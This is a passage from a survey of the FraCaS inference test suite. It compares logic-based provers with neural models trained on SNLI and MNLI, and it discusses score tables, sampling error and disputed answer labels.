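To run these steps automatically, NatLog first parses both sentences and uses hand-written patterns to find words such as "no" and "without" and mark how far their effect extends. It then needs an alignment, the list of edits that link the two sentences. A classifier assigns a relation to each edit, using features such as whether WordNet, a database of word relations, lists two words as synonyms or opposites. MacCartney and Manning trained the classifier on 2,449 edits that people had labeled. The projection and joining steps follow fixed rules.

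NatLog relies on alignments from outside the system. For the FraCaS test, a program generated them and people corrected them, so the score leaves out the alignment errors that the system would face on new text.

NatLog answered 70.5% of 183 single-premise problems correctly, compared with 55.7% for always answering Yes. It missed only one of the 44 quantifier problems, and the answer to that one depends on the disputed meaning of "many." It scored 24% on ellipsis, for which it has no rules.

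Most of NatLog's errors are missed inferences. Of the 102 problems with the answer Yes, it labeled 31 unknown, and it wrongly answered Yes to only eight problems. It misses inferences partly because of how it joins relations. "Cat" and "dog" are related by alternation, since no cat is a dog, and so are "dog" and "horse", and "dog" and "Siamese cat". Replacing "cat" with "dog" and then "dog" with "horse" ends in alternation, but replacing "dog" with "Siamese cat" instead ends in reverse entailment. Because joining two alternations can give several results, NatLog treats the outcome as independence and answers unknown. In a simulation with randomly chosen relations, five joins on average were enough to lose all information.

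The method also has no general way to combine several premises, which excludes almost half of FraCaS. Even with one premise, it cannot show that "Not all birds fly" and "Some birds don't fly" mean the same, which is a simple step in first-order logic.

### From sentence to formula

Systems that translate sentences into formulas can combine any number of premises. Mineshima, Martínez-Gómez and colleagues built one in *Higher-order logical inference with compositional semantics* (2015). It first parses each sentence with Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), in which each word has a category that determines what it can combine with. "Every," for instance, combines with a noun to form a noun phrase.

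Each word also has a meaning, written as a function. The meaning of "every" takes two properties F and G and returns the formula ∀x(F(x) → G(x)), which means that everything with property F also has property G. In "Every student comes," the parser combines "every" with "student," which fills in F:

∀x(student(x) → G(x))

It then combines the result with "comes," which fills in G:

∀x(student(x) → come(x))

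The actual entry for "every" has a third slot, which lets a relative clause add a condition. "Every student who works comes" becomes ∀x(student(x) ∧ work(x) → come(x)). Martínez-Gómez, Mineshima and colleagues (2016) published the translation step as a tool called *ccg2lambda*, a name now also used for the whole system. The system uses 57 general templates for grammatical categories and 80 entries for particular words such as quantifiers.

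Problem 067 shows how premises combine. Its premises are that all residents of the North American continent can travel freely within Europe and that every Canadian resident is a resident of that continent. Let C mean "is a Canadian resident", R "is a resident of the North American continent", and T "can travel freely within Europe".

- Premise 1: ∀x(R(x) → T(x))
- Premise 2: ∀x(C(x) → R(x))
- Hypothesis: ∀x(C(x) → T(x))

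To prove the hypothesis, the prover takes an arbitrary Canadian resident. Premise 2 implies that this person resides on the continent, and premise 1 then implies that the person can travel freely within Europe. The proof uses no other facts about the person, so the hypothesis holds for all Canadian residents and the answer is Yes. To answer No, the system would have to prove the negation of the hypothesis. If it can prove neither, it answers unknown.

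First-order logic cannot express "most," because it has no way to state that more than half of one set belongs to another. Mineshima and colleagues therefore used higher-order logic, in which a symbol can stand for a relation between properties. They treated "most" as such a relation and gave the prover rules for it. Under one rule, if most A are B and every B is C, then most A are C. No rule lets the prover replace A with a more specific phrase, so it cannot infer from "Most Europeans can travel freely within Europe" that most Europeans who live outside Europe can do so. The correct answer to that problem (074) is Don't know. They handled verbs in the same way, with a rule that anything a person knows is true and no such rule for "believe."

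Higher-order logic had a reputation for being too slow for practical use, but one higher-order system never reached its 30-second limit on the 181 FraCaS problems it was tested on. Nutcracker, a first-order system run for comparison, timed out on 57. The higher-order system's accuracy was 69%, and Nutcracker's was 50%. Without its higher-order rules, the first system's accuracy fell to 59%. Most of the remaining errors came from the parser, which could not handle phrases like "a lot of."

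A system that answers unknown whenever it finds no proof gets credit for a Don't know problem even if the only reason was a wrong parse or a missing rule. Such a system would be right on 98 of the 334 problems with a definite label, or 29%, even if it never proved anything.

### Proof by ruling out counterexamples

LangPro, a prover that Abzianidze (2016) adapted to the suite in *Natural Solution to FraCaS Entailment Problems*, applies a proof method called a tableau to formulas that stay close to English. To test for entailment, LangPro assumes that the premises are true and the hypothesis false, and works out what such a situation would have to be like. If every possibility leads to a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the hypothesis follows. To test for contradiction, it instead assumes that the premises and the hypothesis are all true.

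The premises of problem 211 are that all elephants are large animals and that Dumbo is a small elephant. The hypothesis is that Dumbo is a small animal, and the answer is No. A simple first-order translation makes "small" and "large" plain properties of Dumbo. The premises then imply that he is both small and large, which is a contradiction. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover could prove both the hypothesis and its negation.

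LangPro avoids this because it treats "small" as a relation between a thing and a comparison class. Its proof runs as follows:

1. Assume that both premises are true and that Dumbo is a small animal.
2. Dumbo is a small elephant, so he is an elephant.
3. All elephants are large animals, so Dumbo is large for an animal.
4. By assumption Dumbo is also small for an animal, which contradicts step 3.

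Something can be small for an elephant and still large for an animal, so the premises are consistent and only the hypothesis must be rejected.

LangPro attempts the 142 problems in the quantifier, plural, adjective and attitude groups and gets 85% right. It uses two CCG parsers and accepts a proof from either parse; with a single parser it scores about 80%. Abzianidze compared systems on the 92 single-premise problems in these groups, which is a fairer comparison than the overall scores. LangPro and NatLog both scored 88%, and ccg2lambda scored 78%.

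### Proofs in Coq

Chatzikyriakidis and Luo (2014), in *Natural Language Inference in Coq*, treated entailments as theorems to prove in Coq, a proof assistant. The user builds a proof from commands, and Coq checks every step. They gave each common noun its own type and made men a subtype of humans, so proving that "Some man runs" entails "Some human runs" takes little extra work. They proved selected FraCaS examples and also wrote commands that let Coq complete those proofs automatically.

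In *A Type-Theoretical system for the FraCaS test suite* (2017), Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis extended the approach to five whole groups and got 83% of 174 problems right. Their system starts from a treebank, a collection of ready-made parses that other researchers had built for FraCaS, so ambiguous sentences and parser errors never arise. Their 2019 version added verbs, anaphora and ellipsis.

Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2020) completed coverage of the suite in *FraCaS*, a paper on time and tense. They gave each verb a start time and an end time, and added a rule that a given action happens only once. In problem 279, Smith wrote a novel in 1991, and the hypothesis is that Smith wrote it in 1992. "It" refers to the same novel, so the rule makes the two periods of writing identical. No period lies within both 1991 and 1992, so the answer is No. In problem 280, the hypothesis is that Smith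 wrote *a* novel in 1992. The two novels may be different, so the rule does not apply and the answer is Don't know.

This version gets 73% of the temporal problems right and 81% of the whole suite. But adding time lowered accuracy on other groups of problems, including comparatives, where it fell from 87% to 65%. For example, in "ITEL won more orders than APCOM did," the system assigns a time to the winning before it restores the words missing after "did." The proof fails because the two companies' wins need separate times.

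### Comparatives as degrees

The 2017 Coq system interpreted "Ann is taller than Bob" roughly as "if Bob is tall, so is Ann," without representing height. That is enough to solve problem 220, which asks whether a computer is fast if it is faster than another fast computer. But if Ann and Bob are both tall, this definition makes each taller than the other.

Haruta, Mineshima and Bekki (2020), in *Logical Inferences with Comparatives and Generalized Quantifiers*, instead used degrees, as many semanticists do. They write tall(x, d) for "x is at least d tall." Someone who is 180 cm tall is also at least 170 cm tall, so a person satisfies every degree up to their height. "Ann is taller than Bob" means that Ann satisfies some degree that Bob does not:

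∃d(tall(Ann, d) ∧ ¬tall(Bob, d))

This formula holds only if Ann's height is greater than Bob's. It is first-order, so fast, fully automatic provers can work with it.

The same analysis covers "more orders than," with numbers as the degrees. Problem 235 has the premises "ITEL won more orders than APCOM" and "APCOM won ten orders," and the hypothesis that ITEL won at least eleven orders. In simplified notation, let won(a, n) mean that company a won at least n orders.

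- Premise 1: ∃n(won(ITEL, n) ∧ ¬won(APCOM, n))
- Premise 2: won(APCOM, 10)
- Hypothesis: won(ITEL, 11)

The proof has three steps:

1. By premise 1, there is a number n such that ITEL won at least n orders and APCOM did not.
2. APCOM won at least ten orders, so it also won at least nine, at least eight and so on. If n were ten or less, APCOM would have won at least n orders, which contradicts step 1. So n is greater than ten.
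3. Since n is a whole number, it is at least eleven. ITEL won at least n orders, so it won at least eleven.

Step 2 uses an axiom, supplied by Haruta and colleagues, that anyone who satisfies a degree also satisfies every lower one. Step 3 uses the prover's built-in arithmetic.

Haruta, Mineshima and Bekki (2022), in *Implementing Natural Language Inference for comparatives*, extended the system to adverbs and more quantifiers and raised accuracy on the comparatives from 77% to 90%. One remaining error involves the sentence "APCOM has a more important customer than ITEL", which can mean that the customer is more important than ITEL is (244) or than the customer ITEL has (245). The system produces only the first reading, so it misses problem 245. When the system can prove neither the hypothesis nor its negation, it searches for a counterexample. Its "unknown" answers are therefore sometimes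 based on evidence that the hypothesis does not follow, but it also answers "unknown" when it times out.

### Accuracy by group

The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash marks a group that a system did not attempt. For the two versions by Haruta and colleagues, the figures in parentheses include corrections they wrote by hand for particular words.

| | NatLog (2008) | ccg2lambda (2015) | LangPro (2016) | Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis, 2019 version | Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis, 2020 version | Haruta and colleagues, 2020 | Haruta and colleagues, 2022 |
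|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems covered | single-premise only | all | all | all | all | all | all |
| Parses | automatic, but alignments corrected by hand | automatic | automatic | ready-made | ready-made | automatic | automatic |
| Number attempted | 183 | 181 | 142 | 259 | 337 | 126 | 139 |
| Quantifiers | 98 | 77 | 93 | 96 | 93 | 92 (95) | 97 (99) |
| Plurals | 75 | 67 | 73 | 82 | 79 | – | – |
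| Anaphora | 50 | – | – | 86 | 79 | – | – |
| Ellipsis | 24 | – | – | 87 | 81 | – | – |
| Adjectives | 80 | 68 | 73 | 95 | 95 | 86 (95) | 82 (95) |
| Comparatives | 81 | 48 | – | 87 | 65 | 77 (84) | 90 (90) |
| Temporal reference | 58 | – | – | – | 73 | – | – |
| Verbs | 63 | 63 | – | 75 | 75 | – | – |
| Attitudes | 89 | 77 | 92 | 92 | 85 | – | 92 (92) |
| All attempted | 70 | 69 | 85 | 89 | 81 | – | – |

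The bottom row can't be used to rank the systems because they attempted different problems. Some figures are also unstable because they come from small groups of problems. One verb problem changes a score by 12.5 points, and NatLog's 50% on anaphora comes from solving three of six problems. Always answering Yes would score 61% on the comparatives, which is higher than ccg2lambda's score.

The evidence is strongest for quantifiers, the largest group. Every system attempted them, and all but ccg2lambda scored above 90%, using methods as different as sentence edits and logical formulas. The results for anaphora and ellipsis are much less certain, because the only high scores come from a system that was given ready-made parses. Abzianidze skipped ellipsis because CCG parsers get almost all of those sentences wrong.

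### Rules written for the test

Most of the developers could see the problems and the answers while they wrote their rules. MacCartney and Manning say that they developed NatLog with FraCaS in mind and that their results are not a proper test on unseen data. They add that they did not train NatLog on the suite and that it could not have learned the suite's biases, or it would have learned to answer Yes more often on ellipsis. Mineshima and colleagues say that their templates are not specific to FraCaS, but also note that they did not test on unseen or real text.

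Some rules clearly come from the suite's answers. Abzianidze treated "few" as a small number and "many" as a large proportion solely because the FraCaS answers require it. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that Jones could leave several times, but they kept the rule that an action happens only once, since nothing in the suite contradicts it. Haruta and colleagues' hand-written corrections include joining "law lecturer" and "legal authority" into single terms for problems 214 and 215, one of the changes that raised their adjective score from 82% to 95%.

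A logic-based system's FraCaS score is better evidence about the theory behind it than about how it would perform on new sentences. If one set of rules gives the right answer to nine in ten quantifier problems, a semanticist learns that those rules are compatible with each other and with most of the suite. Abzianidze asks readers to treat comparisons between the systems as a measure of what each theory can express.

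Parts of the suite are undemanding even as a test of what a theory can express. When Abzianidze replaced every "most," "several," "many," "the" and plural marker in LangPro's formulas with "a," accuracy fell only from 85% to 81%. A prover can apparently solve most of these problems without representing the meanings of the replaced expressions.

Results on SICK, the caption-based corpus, suggest that the systems are not merely fitted to FraCaS. On its test set of 4,927 problems, the 2022 system by Haruta and colleagues scored 82% and LangPro scored 81%. Always giving the most common answer would score 57%. But SICK sentences are short and simple, which makes them easier to parse.

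### Ordinary text

News text is much harder for these systems. The premises in the third PASCAL challenge average 35 words, against 11 in FraCaS, and longer premises need more edits, each of which can go wrong. NatLog scored 59% on the challenge's test set, where about half the answers are yes. It answered yes to only 26% of the problems and was right on 70% of those. NatLog helped only as a supplement. Adding it to a system that relied on approximate matching raised that system's accuracy from 60.5% to 64.5%, or 32 more correct answers out of 800.

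According to MacCartney and Manning, an early system that translated sentences fully into first-order logic found a proof for fewer than 4% of the problems in the first PASCAL challenge. A prover needs a correct formula for the whole premise, and even a person would struggle to write one for a sentence about costs that grew "more than expected, even after adjusting for inflation."

Provers also lack most everyday knowledge. A reader told that a sink overflowed would conclude that the floor got wet, but NatLog has no rule for this. Automatically adding facts helps. The 2022 system by Haruta and colleagues improved from 76% to 82% on SICK when it looked up word relations in WordNet and a similar database of verbs.

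Looking up facts can also cause errors. One SICK premise describes someone standing on the seat of a black and white motorcycle. The system looked up "black" and "white," found that they are opposites, and added an axiom that nothing is both. The axiom made the premise a contradiction, from which anything follows, so the system wrongly concluded that a motorcycle rider was standing on the seat of a white motorcycle.

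## How do models trained on SNLI or MNLI score on FraCaS?

Models trained on SNLI or MNLI do only a little better on FraCaS than a program that answers Yes every time. In 2016 Bowman tested five neural networks trained on SNLI, and the best got two more problems right than that program, out of 183. In 2020 Haruta and colleagues tested a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, and it got 11 more right than the program, out of 126. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

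### Five sentence encoders

All five of Bowman's networks are sentence encoders. One adds up word vectors and another is an LSTM. Both are larger versions of encoders from the 2015 SNLI paper, whose error analysis suggested that a model with explicit information about sentence structure would do better. The other three networks put that suggestion to the test. They are versions of SPINN, the Stack-augmented Parser-Interpreter Neural Network, which combines word vectors in the order that a parse of the sentence dictates. For "The cat sat down," it works as follows:

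1. It puts the vectors for "the" and "cat" on a stack and replaces them with one vector for "the cat."
2. It adds the vectors for "sat" and "down" to the stack and replaces them with one vector for "sat down."
3. It combines the vectors for "the cat" and "sat down" into a vector for the whole sentence.

The model combines the parts of a sentence according to its grammar, using the same learned function each time. Logic-based systems build up formulas in a similar way, but they use handwritten rules, whereas this model learns its function from training and produces a list of numbers.

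The simplest version of SPINN does only this. A second version adds a small LSTM that tracks the steps so far, so each combination can take some context into account. Both versions receive ready-made parses. The full version predicts its own parsing steps, and 92.4% of them matched a standard parser's on SNLI. Most sentences still contained a mistake, such as a few words missing from the final vector.

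Bowman trained all five on SNLI and ran them on the 183 single-premise problems that NatLog, the natural logic system, had attempted. He gave them no further training on FraCaS, and pointed out that this put them at a disadvantage because its sentences are unlike captions and the labels mean slightly different things in the two datasets. In problem 141, the premise is "John said Bill had hurt himself" and the hypothesis is "Someone said John had been hurt." The FraCaS answer is Don't know, but an SNLI worker who took both sentences to describe one scene would more likely call them a contradiction.

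The table gives his results in percent. The "Always Yes" column comes from the labels in MacCartney's file, where 102 of the 183 answers are Yes, 60 are Don't know and 21 are No.

| Group | Problems | Always Yes | Sum of word vectors | LSTM | SPINN, parse only | SPINN, parse and LSTM | SPINN, own parser | NatLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 44 | 45 | 57 | 64 | 61 | 64 | 66 | 98 |
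| Plurals | 24 | 58 | 50 | 54 | 67 | 46 | 42 | 75 |
| Anaphora | 6 | 83 | 83 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 83 | 50 |
| Ellipsis | 25 | 76 | 68 | 64 | 64 | 48 | 44 | 24 |
| Adjectives | 15 | 40 | 40 | 47 | 33 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Comparatives | 16 | 56 | 63 | 56 | 31 | 38 | 56 | 81 |
| Temporal reference | 36 | 47 | 44 | 44 | 56 | 53 | 39 | 58 |
| Verbs | 8 | 75 | 63 | 63 | 38 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Attitudes | 9 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 44 | 33 | 44 | 89 |
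| All | 183 | 56 | 55 | 57 | 55 | 51 | 51 | 70 |
| SNLI test set | | 34 | 77.2 | 80.6 | 80.9 | 83.2 | 82.6 | – |

The LSTM did best of the neural networks, with 104 correct answers. The full SPINN got 93, nine fewer than always answering Yes would get. NatLog got 129, and even the prototype that MacCartney and Manning tested in 2007 scored 60%. The comparison favors NatLog, whose developers could see the problems and used hand-corrected alignments, but those advantages don't explain why the networks did little or no better than always answering Yes.

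### Where the networks matched NatLog

The networks matched or beat NatLog on anaphora, ellipsis and verbs, apart from one low score on verbs. Bowman also includes temporal reference, although NatLog got one more problem right there than the best network.

The correct answer is "yes" for 30 of the 39 problems in the anaphora, ellipsis and verb groups. The sum of word vectors got 27 right, the LSTM 25 and NatLog 14. NatLog outputs "unknown" when it has no rule for a construction, so it gets most of the ellipsis problems wrong. A network that tends to predict entailment when the sentences share most of their words would get many of them right without restoring any missing words.

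The model that sums word vectors, and so ignores word order, scores best on ellipsis. Problems 183 and 184 share the premise "Smith represents his company and so does Jones." One hypothesis, that Jones represents Smith's company, follows on one reading, while the other, that Smith represents Jones' company, does not follow. The model's inputs for the two hypotheses differ only in the spelling of the possessive. Its high score suggests that a model can do well on the ellipsis problems without working out who did what.

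NatLog's lead comes from the quantifier, plural, adjective, comparative and attitude groups, which its theory was meant to cover. It got 94 of their 108 problems right, compared with 63 for the LSTM and 55 for always answering Yes. In the attitude group, where a single verb can decide the answer, NatLog missed one of the nine problems, while the three versions of SPINN missed five or six.

### Reading every quantifier as "some"

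Quantifiers are the only group in which all five networks beat the Yes-only program, scoring 57% to 66% against its 45%. On these scores alone, the networks appear to have learned something about quantifiers from photo captions.

The models could have reached these scores without distinguishing one quantifier from another. A system that read every quantifier as "some" would answer Yes when the hypothesis drops a phrase such as "on time" or only rewords the premise, and Don't know when the hypothesis adds a phrase. This policy gets 29 of the 44 problems right, or 66%, the same score as the best network.

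The policy gets all 13 problems that contain "no," "neither," "few" or "at most ten" wrong. It gets 29 of the other 31 right, missing one with "many" and one with "most." For example, it fails problem 022, in which no delegate finished the report on time, but correctly answers problem 023, which is the same inference with "some."

Bowman published only totals for each group, so his figures do not show whether the networks behaved this way. But a score in the sixties is not evidence that a model handles monotonicity. To show that, a system has to get the "no" and "at most ten" problems right, and NatLog got all of them right.

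### Better on SNLI, worse on FraCaS

Parse trees improved accuracy on SNLI. The version of SPINN with parses and an LSTM scored 83.2%, compared with 80.6% for the plain LSTM. On premises of 20 words or more, the scores were 80.2% and 76.7%. Parses also helped with negation. When "not" appeared only in the hypothesis, the LSTM was right 67% of the time, compared with more than 73% for all three versions of SPINN. Bowman suggests that a parse makes it easier to identify the part of the sentence that "not" applies to.

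The two networks with the highest SNLI scores have the lowest FraCaS scores, below even the sum of word vectors, which is the weakest on SNLI. Bowman called the weak inverse relation "striking and somewhat mysterious." The correlation across the five networks is about −0.66, but five points are too few to rule out chance, and only 11 problems separate the best network from the worst. Bowman warned against reading much into the scores for single groups of problems, which consist of variants of a few sentences.

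A safer conclusion is that a gain of a few points on SNLI does not predict a gain on FraCaS. Bowman did not find the poor results surprising, because SNLI is limited to captions and to the kinds of inference its instructions encouraged. The results are also evidence against the hope that parse trees alone would lead a network to learn the general rules of composition. Networks given parses showing which words belonged together still did not learn, from more than half a million captions, how "few" or "tried to" affects the rest of a sentence.

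### BERT and an attention model

Haruta and colleagues included two newer networks in the tests of their 2020 logic-based system for comparatives. These were the Decomposable Attention model, a simple network trained on SNLI, and the smaller of the two original BERT models, fine-tuned on MNLI. There was good reason to expect BERT to do better, because it had already been trained on ordinary text and MNLI covers a wider range of language than SNLI.

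The evaluation covered 126 problems from three groups. For the 51 with more than one premise, the researchers tried keeping the premises as separate sentences and joining them with commas and "and," then used whichever format gave the better accuracy, which favors the networks slightly.

| Group | Problems | Always Yes | Attention model (SNLI) | BERT (MNLI) | Logic-based system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
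| Quantifiers | 73 | 49 | 59 | 64 | 92 |
| Adjectives | 22 | 41 | 45 | 45 | 86 |
| Comparatives | 31 | 61 | 61 | 58 | 77 |
| All | 126 | 51 | 57 | 60 | 87 |

Haruta and colleagues report slightly lower majority baselines, 48% for quantifiers and 39% for adjectives, but their own label counts give the figures shown here. The bottom row combines the three groups.

BERT's advantage over the Yes-only program comes entirely from quantifiers, where it got 47 problems right and the program would get 36. On adjectives it was one problem ahead, and on comparatives one behind. Its 64% on quantifiers equals the score of Bowman's LSTM, which was tested on only the 44 single-premise problems. So BERT shows no clear improvement over the LSTM in the group with the most problems, although it did much better than an LSTM on the corpora themselves. The reservation about NatLog's score also applies to the logic-based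 system's 87%.

### Mickey, Dumbo and arithmetic

Haruta and colleagues give a few examples that their system solved and both networks missed. They picked these to illustrate particular weaknesses, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

Problem 209 has two premises, "Mickey is a small animal" and "Dumbo is a large animal." The hypothesis is "Mickey is larger than Dumbo," and both networks answered Yes. The correct answer takes three steps:

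1. Dumbo is large for an animal, so his size is above the standard for animals.
2. Mickey is small for an animal, so his size is below that standard.
3. Dumbo is therefore larger than Mickey, and the hypothesis is false.

Problem 209 requires knowing the meanings of "small," "large" and "larger" and attaching each adjective to the right animal, but it requires no facts about mice or elephants. Problem 208 has the same premises and the hypothesis "Mickey is smaller than Dumbo," so changing one word turns the answer from No to Yes. Nearly every word of problem 209's hypothesis has a match in the premises, if "large" counts as a match for "larger." A model that relied on such matches would miss that "large" describes Dumbo.

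Because FraCaS has so few comparative problems, Haruta and colleagues also made a set of 105 problems on adjectives, comparatives and numbers. They took some from a linguistics paper and made others by adding negation, changing numbers, or swapping premise and hypothesis. An expert in linguistics checked the labels. On this set, the attention model scored 51%, BERT 55%, and Haruta and colleagues' own system 77%. Always giving the most common answer would score 48%.

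In one of the new problems, the premises are that John is 5 cm taller than Bob and that Bob is 170 cm tall. Both networks answered No to the hypothesis that John is 175 cm tall. In another, the premises are that neither Bob nor John is tall, and the hypothesis is that John is taller than Bob. The premises don't settle this, since two people who are not tall can differ in height. BERT answered No and the attention model answered Yes.

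Haruta and colleagues considered these results predictable because neither SNLI nor MNLI targets logical and numerical inference. They doubted that more data would easily fix the problem, since comparatives, numbers and quantifiers combine in so many ways that effective training examples are hard to generate.

### Stronger classifiers and translated versions

Other classifiers trained on MNLI score higher than BERT. *LoNLI* (2021) lists accuracies on the MNLI test set of 84.5% for BERT, 90.2% for the large version of RoBERTa and 91.3% for the large version of DeBERTa. RoBERTa is a BERT model trained for longer on more text, and DeBERTa changes how attention handles word positions. Few FraCaS results broken down by group are available for either model. The figures from 2016 and 2020 therefore do not show how the best MNLI classifiers would do on FraCaS, and a six-point gain on MNLI is weak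 evidence that they would do better.

Språkbanken Text's *SweNLI 1.0* has since made the same kind of test routine in Swedish. It uses a machine translation of MNLI for training and a manual translation of FraCaS, with some adaptation to Swedish, for testing. Developers can therefore measure how much a model learns about FraCaS problems from crowdsourced pairs, although errors in the machine translation may also lower its score.

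SweNLI's main measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. A perfect score is 1, and agreement no better than chance scores about 0. The correction matters because the labels in FraCaS are unbalanced. On Bowman's 183 problems, a program that always answered Yes would have an accuracy of 56% and an alpha of about −0.21. A network with similar accuracy could have a higher alpha if it got some No and Don't know problems right, so it may have a little real ability that accuracy alone doesn't show.

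SweNLI is part of Superlim, a wider set of Swedish language tests. In *Superlim* (2023), Berdicevskis, Bouma and colleagues reported that none of the models they tried came close to the maximum score on any task. This fits the English results, but because it covers the whole benchmark, it does not show which FraCaS problems the models missed.

*COLE* (2025), a benchmark used to assess large language models, includes French versions of FraCaS and of the part of MNLI drawn from the 9/11 Commission report.

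## How far can a FraCaS score be trusted?

FraCaS can show that one system is far better than another on quantifiers, but it is too small to rank systems with similar scores. On comparatives, the scores of BERT and a program that always answers Yes differ by a single problem. Some of the suite's answers are also disputable, and ordinary speakers do not always give the answers its writers expected.

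### Sampling error

A score on 73 quantifier problems is an estimate of how a system would do on a much larger pool of similar problems. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure 95% of the time. Wilson's formula suits small samples. For a proportion p of n problems, with z = 1.96, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

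BERT got 47 of the 73 quantifier problems right, so p is 0.644 and the formula gives 0.637 ± 0.107, or 53% to 74%. It got 10 of the 22 adjective problems right, which gives an interval of 27% to 65%. The lower limit is below the 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers.

The table gives scores in percent with their intervals. Haruta and colleagues tested BERT alongside their logic-based system. The RoBERTa figures are from *Combining Event Semantics and Degree Semantics for Natural Language Inference* (Haruta, Mineshima and Bekki, 2020), which tested a version trained on MNLI on the same problems.

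| Group | Problems | Always Yes | BERT | RoBERTa | Logic-based system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 73 | 49 | 64 (53–74) | 73 (61–82) | 92 (83–96) |
| Adjectives | 22 | 41 | 45 (27–65) | 45 (27–65) | 86 (67–95) |
| Comparatives | 31 | 61 | 58 (41–74) | 52 (35–68) | 77 (60–89) |

Because the systems answered the same problems, a sharper comparison uses only those that one got right and the other wrong. If two systems were equally good, each of these problems would be equally likely to favor either one. Haruta and colleagues published totals without a full list of answers, but the totals constrain how lopsided the split was.

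On quantifiers, BERT missed 26 problems and the logic-based system missed six. The least favorable case for the logic-based system is that they missed no problem in common, so that it alone solved 26 problems and BERT alone solved six. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 1,900 tries. For adjectives, the least favorable split is 12 to 3, which would happen about once in 28 tries. Chance alone would therefore rarely produce either lead. It may explain the lead on comparatives, where the split could be as even as 13 to 7, and a fair coin would produce one at least that uneven about one time in four.

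BERT's lead of 11 quantifier problems over always answering Yes is less secure. If BERT got right every problem that the Yes-only program did, plus 11 more, the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the totals also allow a case where 37 problems were answered correctly only by BERT and 26 only by the Yes-only program, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. RoBERTa's lead of 17 problems over the Yes-only program is significant even in the least favorable case. Its six-problem lead over BERT is significant only if there were almost no problems that BERT got right and RoBERTa got wrong.

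The five networks that Bowman trained on SNLI cannot be ranked by their FraCaS scores. The best scored 57% on 183 problems, with a confidence interval of 50% to 64%. The other four networks' scores fall within that interval, as does the score from always answering Yes.

### Problems that are nearly the same

These calculations treat each problem as independent evidence, but many FraCaS problems are not independent. Problems 018, 019 and 020 differ only in whether the sentence about Europeans begins with "every," "all" or "each." Three more sets of near-copies (034 to 036, 050 to 052 and 066 to 068) vary the same three words, so these 12 problems test about four distinct inferences.

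The comparatives are just as repetitive. Ten of the 31 compare the same two computers, and problems 233 to 235 repeat 230 to 232 without the word "did." In MacCartney's file, problems 108 and 110 have become identical.

A system that solves one near-copy will probably solve the others, so the suite provides less evidence than the same number of unrelated problems would. Statisticians estimate the effective number of problems as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of problems in a cluster and ρ is how strongly results within a cluster agree, from 0 to 1. If the quantifier problems come in threes and ρ is 0.5 (a value chosen only for illustration), the 73 problems count as about 36 independent ones. BERT's interval then widens to 48–78%, which includes the 49% score from always answering Yes. The logic-based system's interval becomes 78–97%, so its lead over BERT still holds, though narrowly.

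No formula corrects for the fact that semanticists picked the problems by hand, or that most developers of logic-based systems could see the answers.

### Answers that are not plain

Of the 41 problems without a plain answer, 13 are in ellipsis, eight in temporal reference, six in quantifiers and five in plurals. Adjectives, comparatives and anaphora have three each.

Most of the 41 involve an ambiguity. "Every representative and client was at the meeting" can be about every representative and every client, or only about people who are both. Whether every representative was there depends on the reading, so the suite lists the problem twice, with the answers "Yes, on one reading" (087) and "Don't know, on one reading" (088). It does the same with three other problems, including one in which John and his colleagues went to a meeting and "they hated it," and the question is whether John hated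 it (129 and 130). A system has to miss one problem in each of these four pairs, and one more because MacCartney's rewording made problems 107 and 109 clash. The highest possible score is therefore 329 out of 334.

Twelve problems have no usable label. Four of these never had a question (276, 305, 309 and 310). Problem 305, for example, is only the sentence "Smith discovered a new species for an hour," which is odd English because a discovery takes no time. The other eight have answers that fit none of the labels. In problem 012, the premise is that few great tenors are poor, the question is whether any are, and the answer is "Not many."

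The answer to problem 213 appears to be reversed. The premises are that all mice are small animals and that Mickey is a large mouse, and the question is whether Mickey is small. The printed answer, marked as doubtful, is yes for a mouse and no for an animal.

MacCartney usually turned "Yes, on one reading" into a plain yes, but not always. Problem 308 asks whether there is a representative to whom Smith wrote every week, given that he "wrote to a representative every week." The answer is yes on one reading and unknown on the other, and MacCartney left the label undefined.

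His usual convention is close to the advice of Cooper and colleagues in Gothenburg, who say a system should find at least one reading on which the inference holds. Requiring the inference to hold on every reading would change 21 answers from Yes to Don't know and lower the score for always answering Yes from 61% to 54%. The choice of convention therefore changes a score by as much as several of the differences between systems.

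Researchers can also leave the awkward problems out, and they do not all leave out the same ones:

| Problems kept | All groups | Ellipsis | Share labeled Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem with a question | 342 | 55 | – |
| A definite label in MacCartney's file | 334 | 55 | 61% |
| A plain answer in the original | 305 | 42 | 59% |
| A definite label and one premise | 183 | 25 | 56% |
| A plain answer and one premise | 165 | 16 | 53% |

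The ellipsis section changes most, because nine of its 25 single-premise problems have the answer "Yes, on one reading." A network that tends to answer Yes gets credit for these without choosing a reading. Always answering Yes scores 76% on all 25 problems and 63% on the 16 left after removing those nine. This is another reason to discount the networks' good results on ellipsis.

Another solution is to let a problem have more than one correct answer. OYXOY, a Greek test suite from 2024 with 1,763 pairs, does this, according to the catalogue *Datasets & Resources*.

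### What ordinary speakers answer

Three groups of researchers have given FraCaS problems to people who had no part in writing them. Cooper and colleagues began with 15 problems, five for each answer. They counted two of the undefined problems as Don't know. They tested 46 people connected with the University of Gothenburg, 14 master's students who had just had a lecture on inference, and 57 Greek speakers and 29 Slovenian speakers recruited through social media.

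Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues analyzed the 46 participants' answers and found that even some of the Yes problems were hard. Problem 212 has four premises: every mouse is a small animal, every elephant is a large one, Mickey is a large mouse, and Dumbo is a small elephant. It follows that Dumbo is larger than Mickey. Some participants answered "don't know," and the researchers suspect that they gave up on combining four premises. The rate of such disagreement on the 15 problems can't be generalized to the whole suite, because the team chose them for being either very clear or troublesome.

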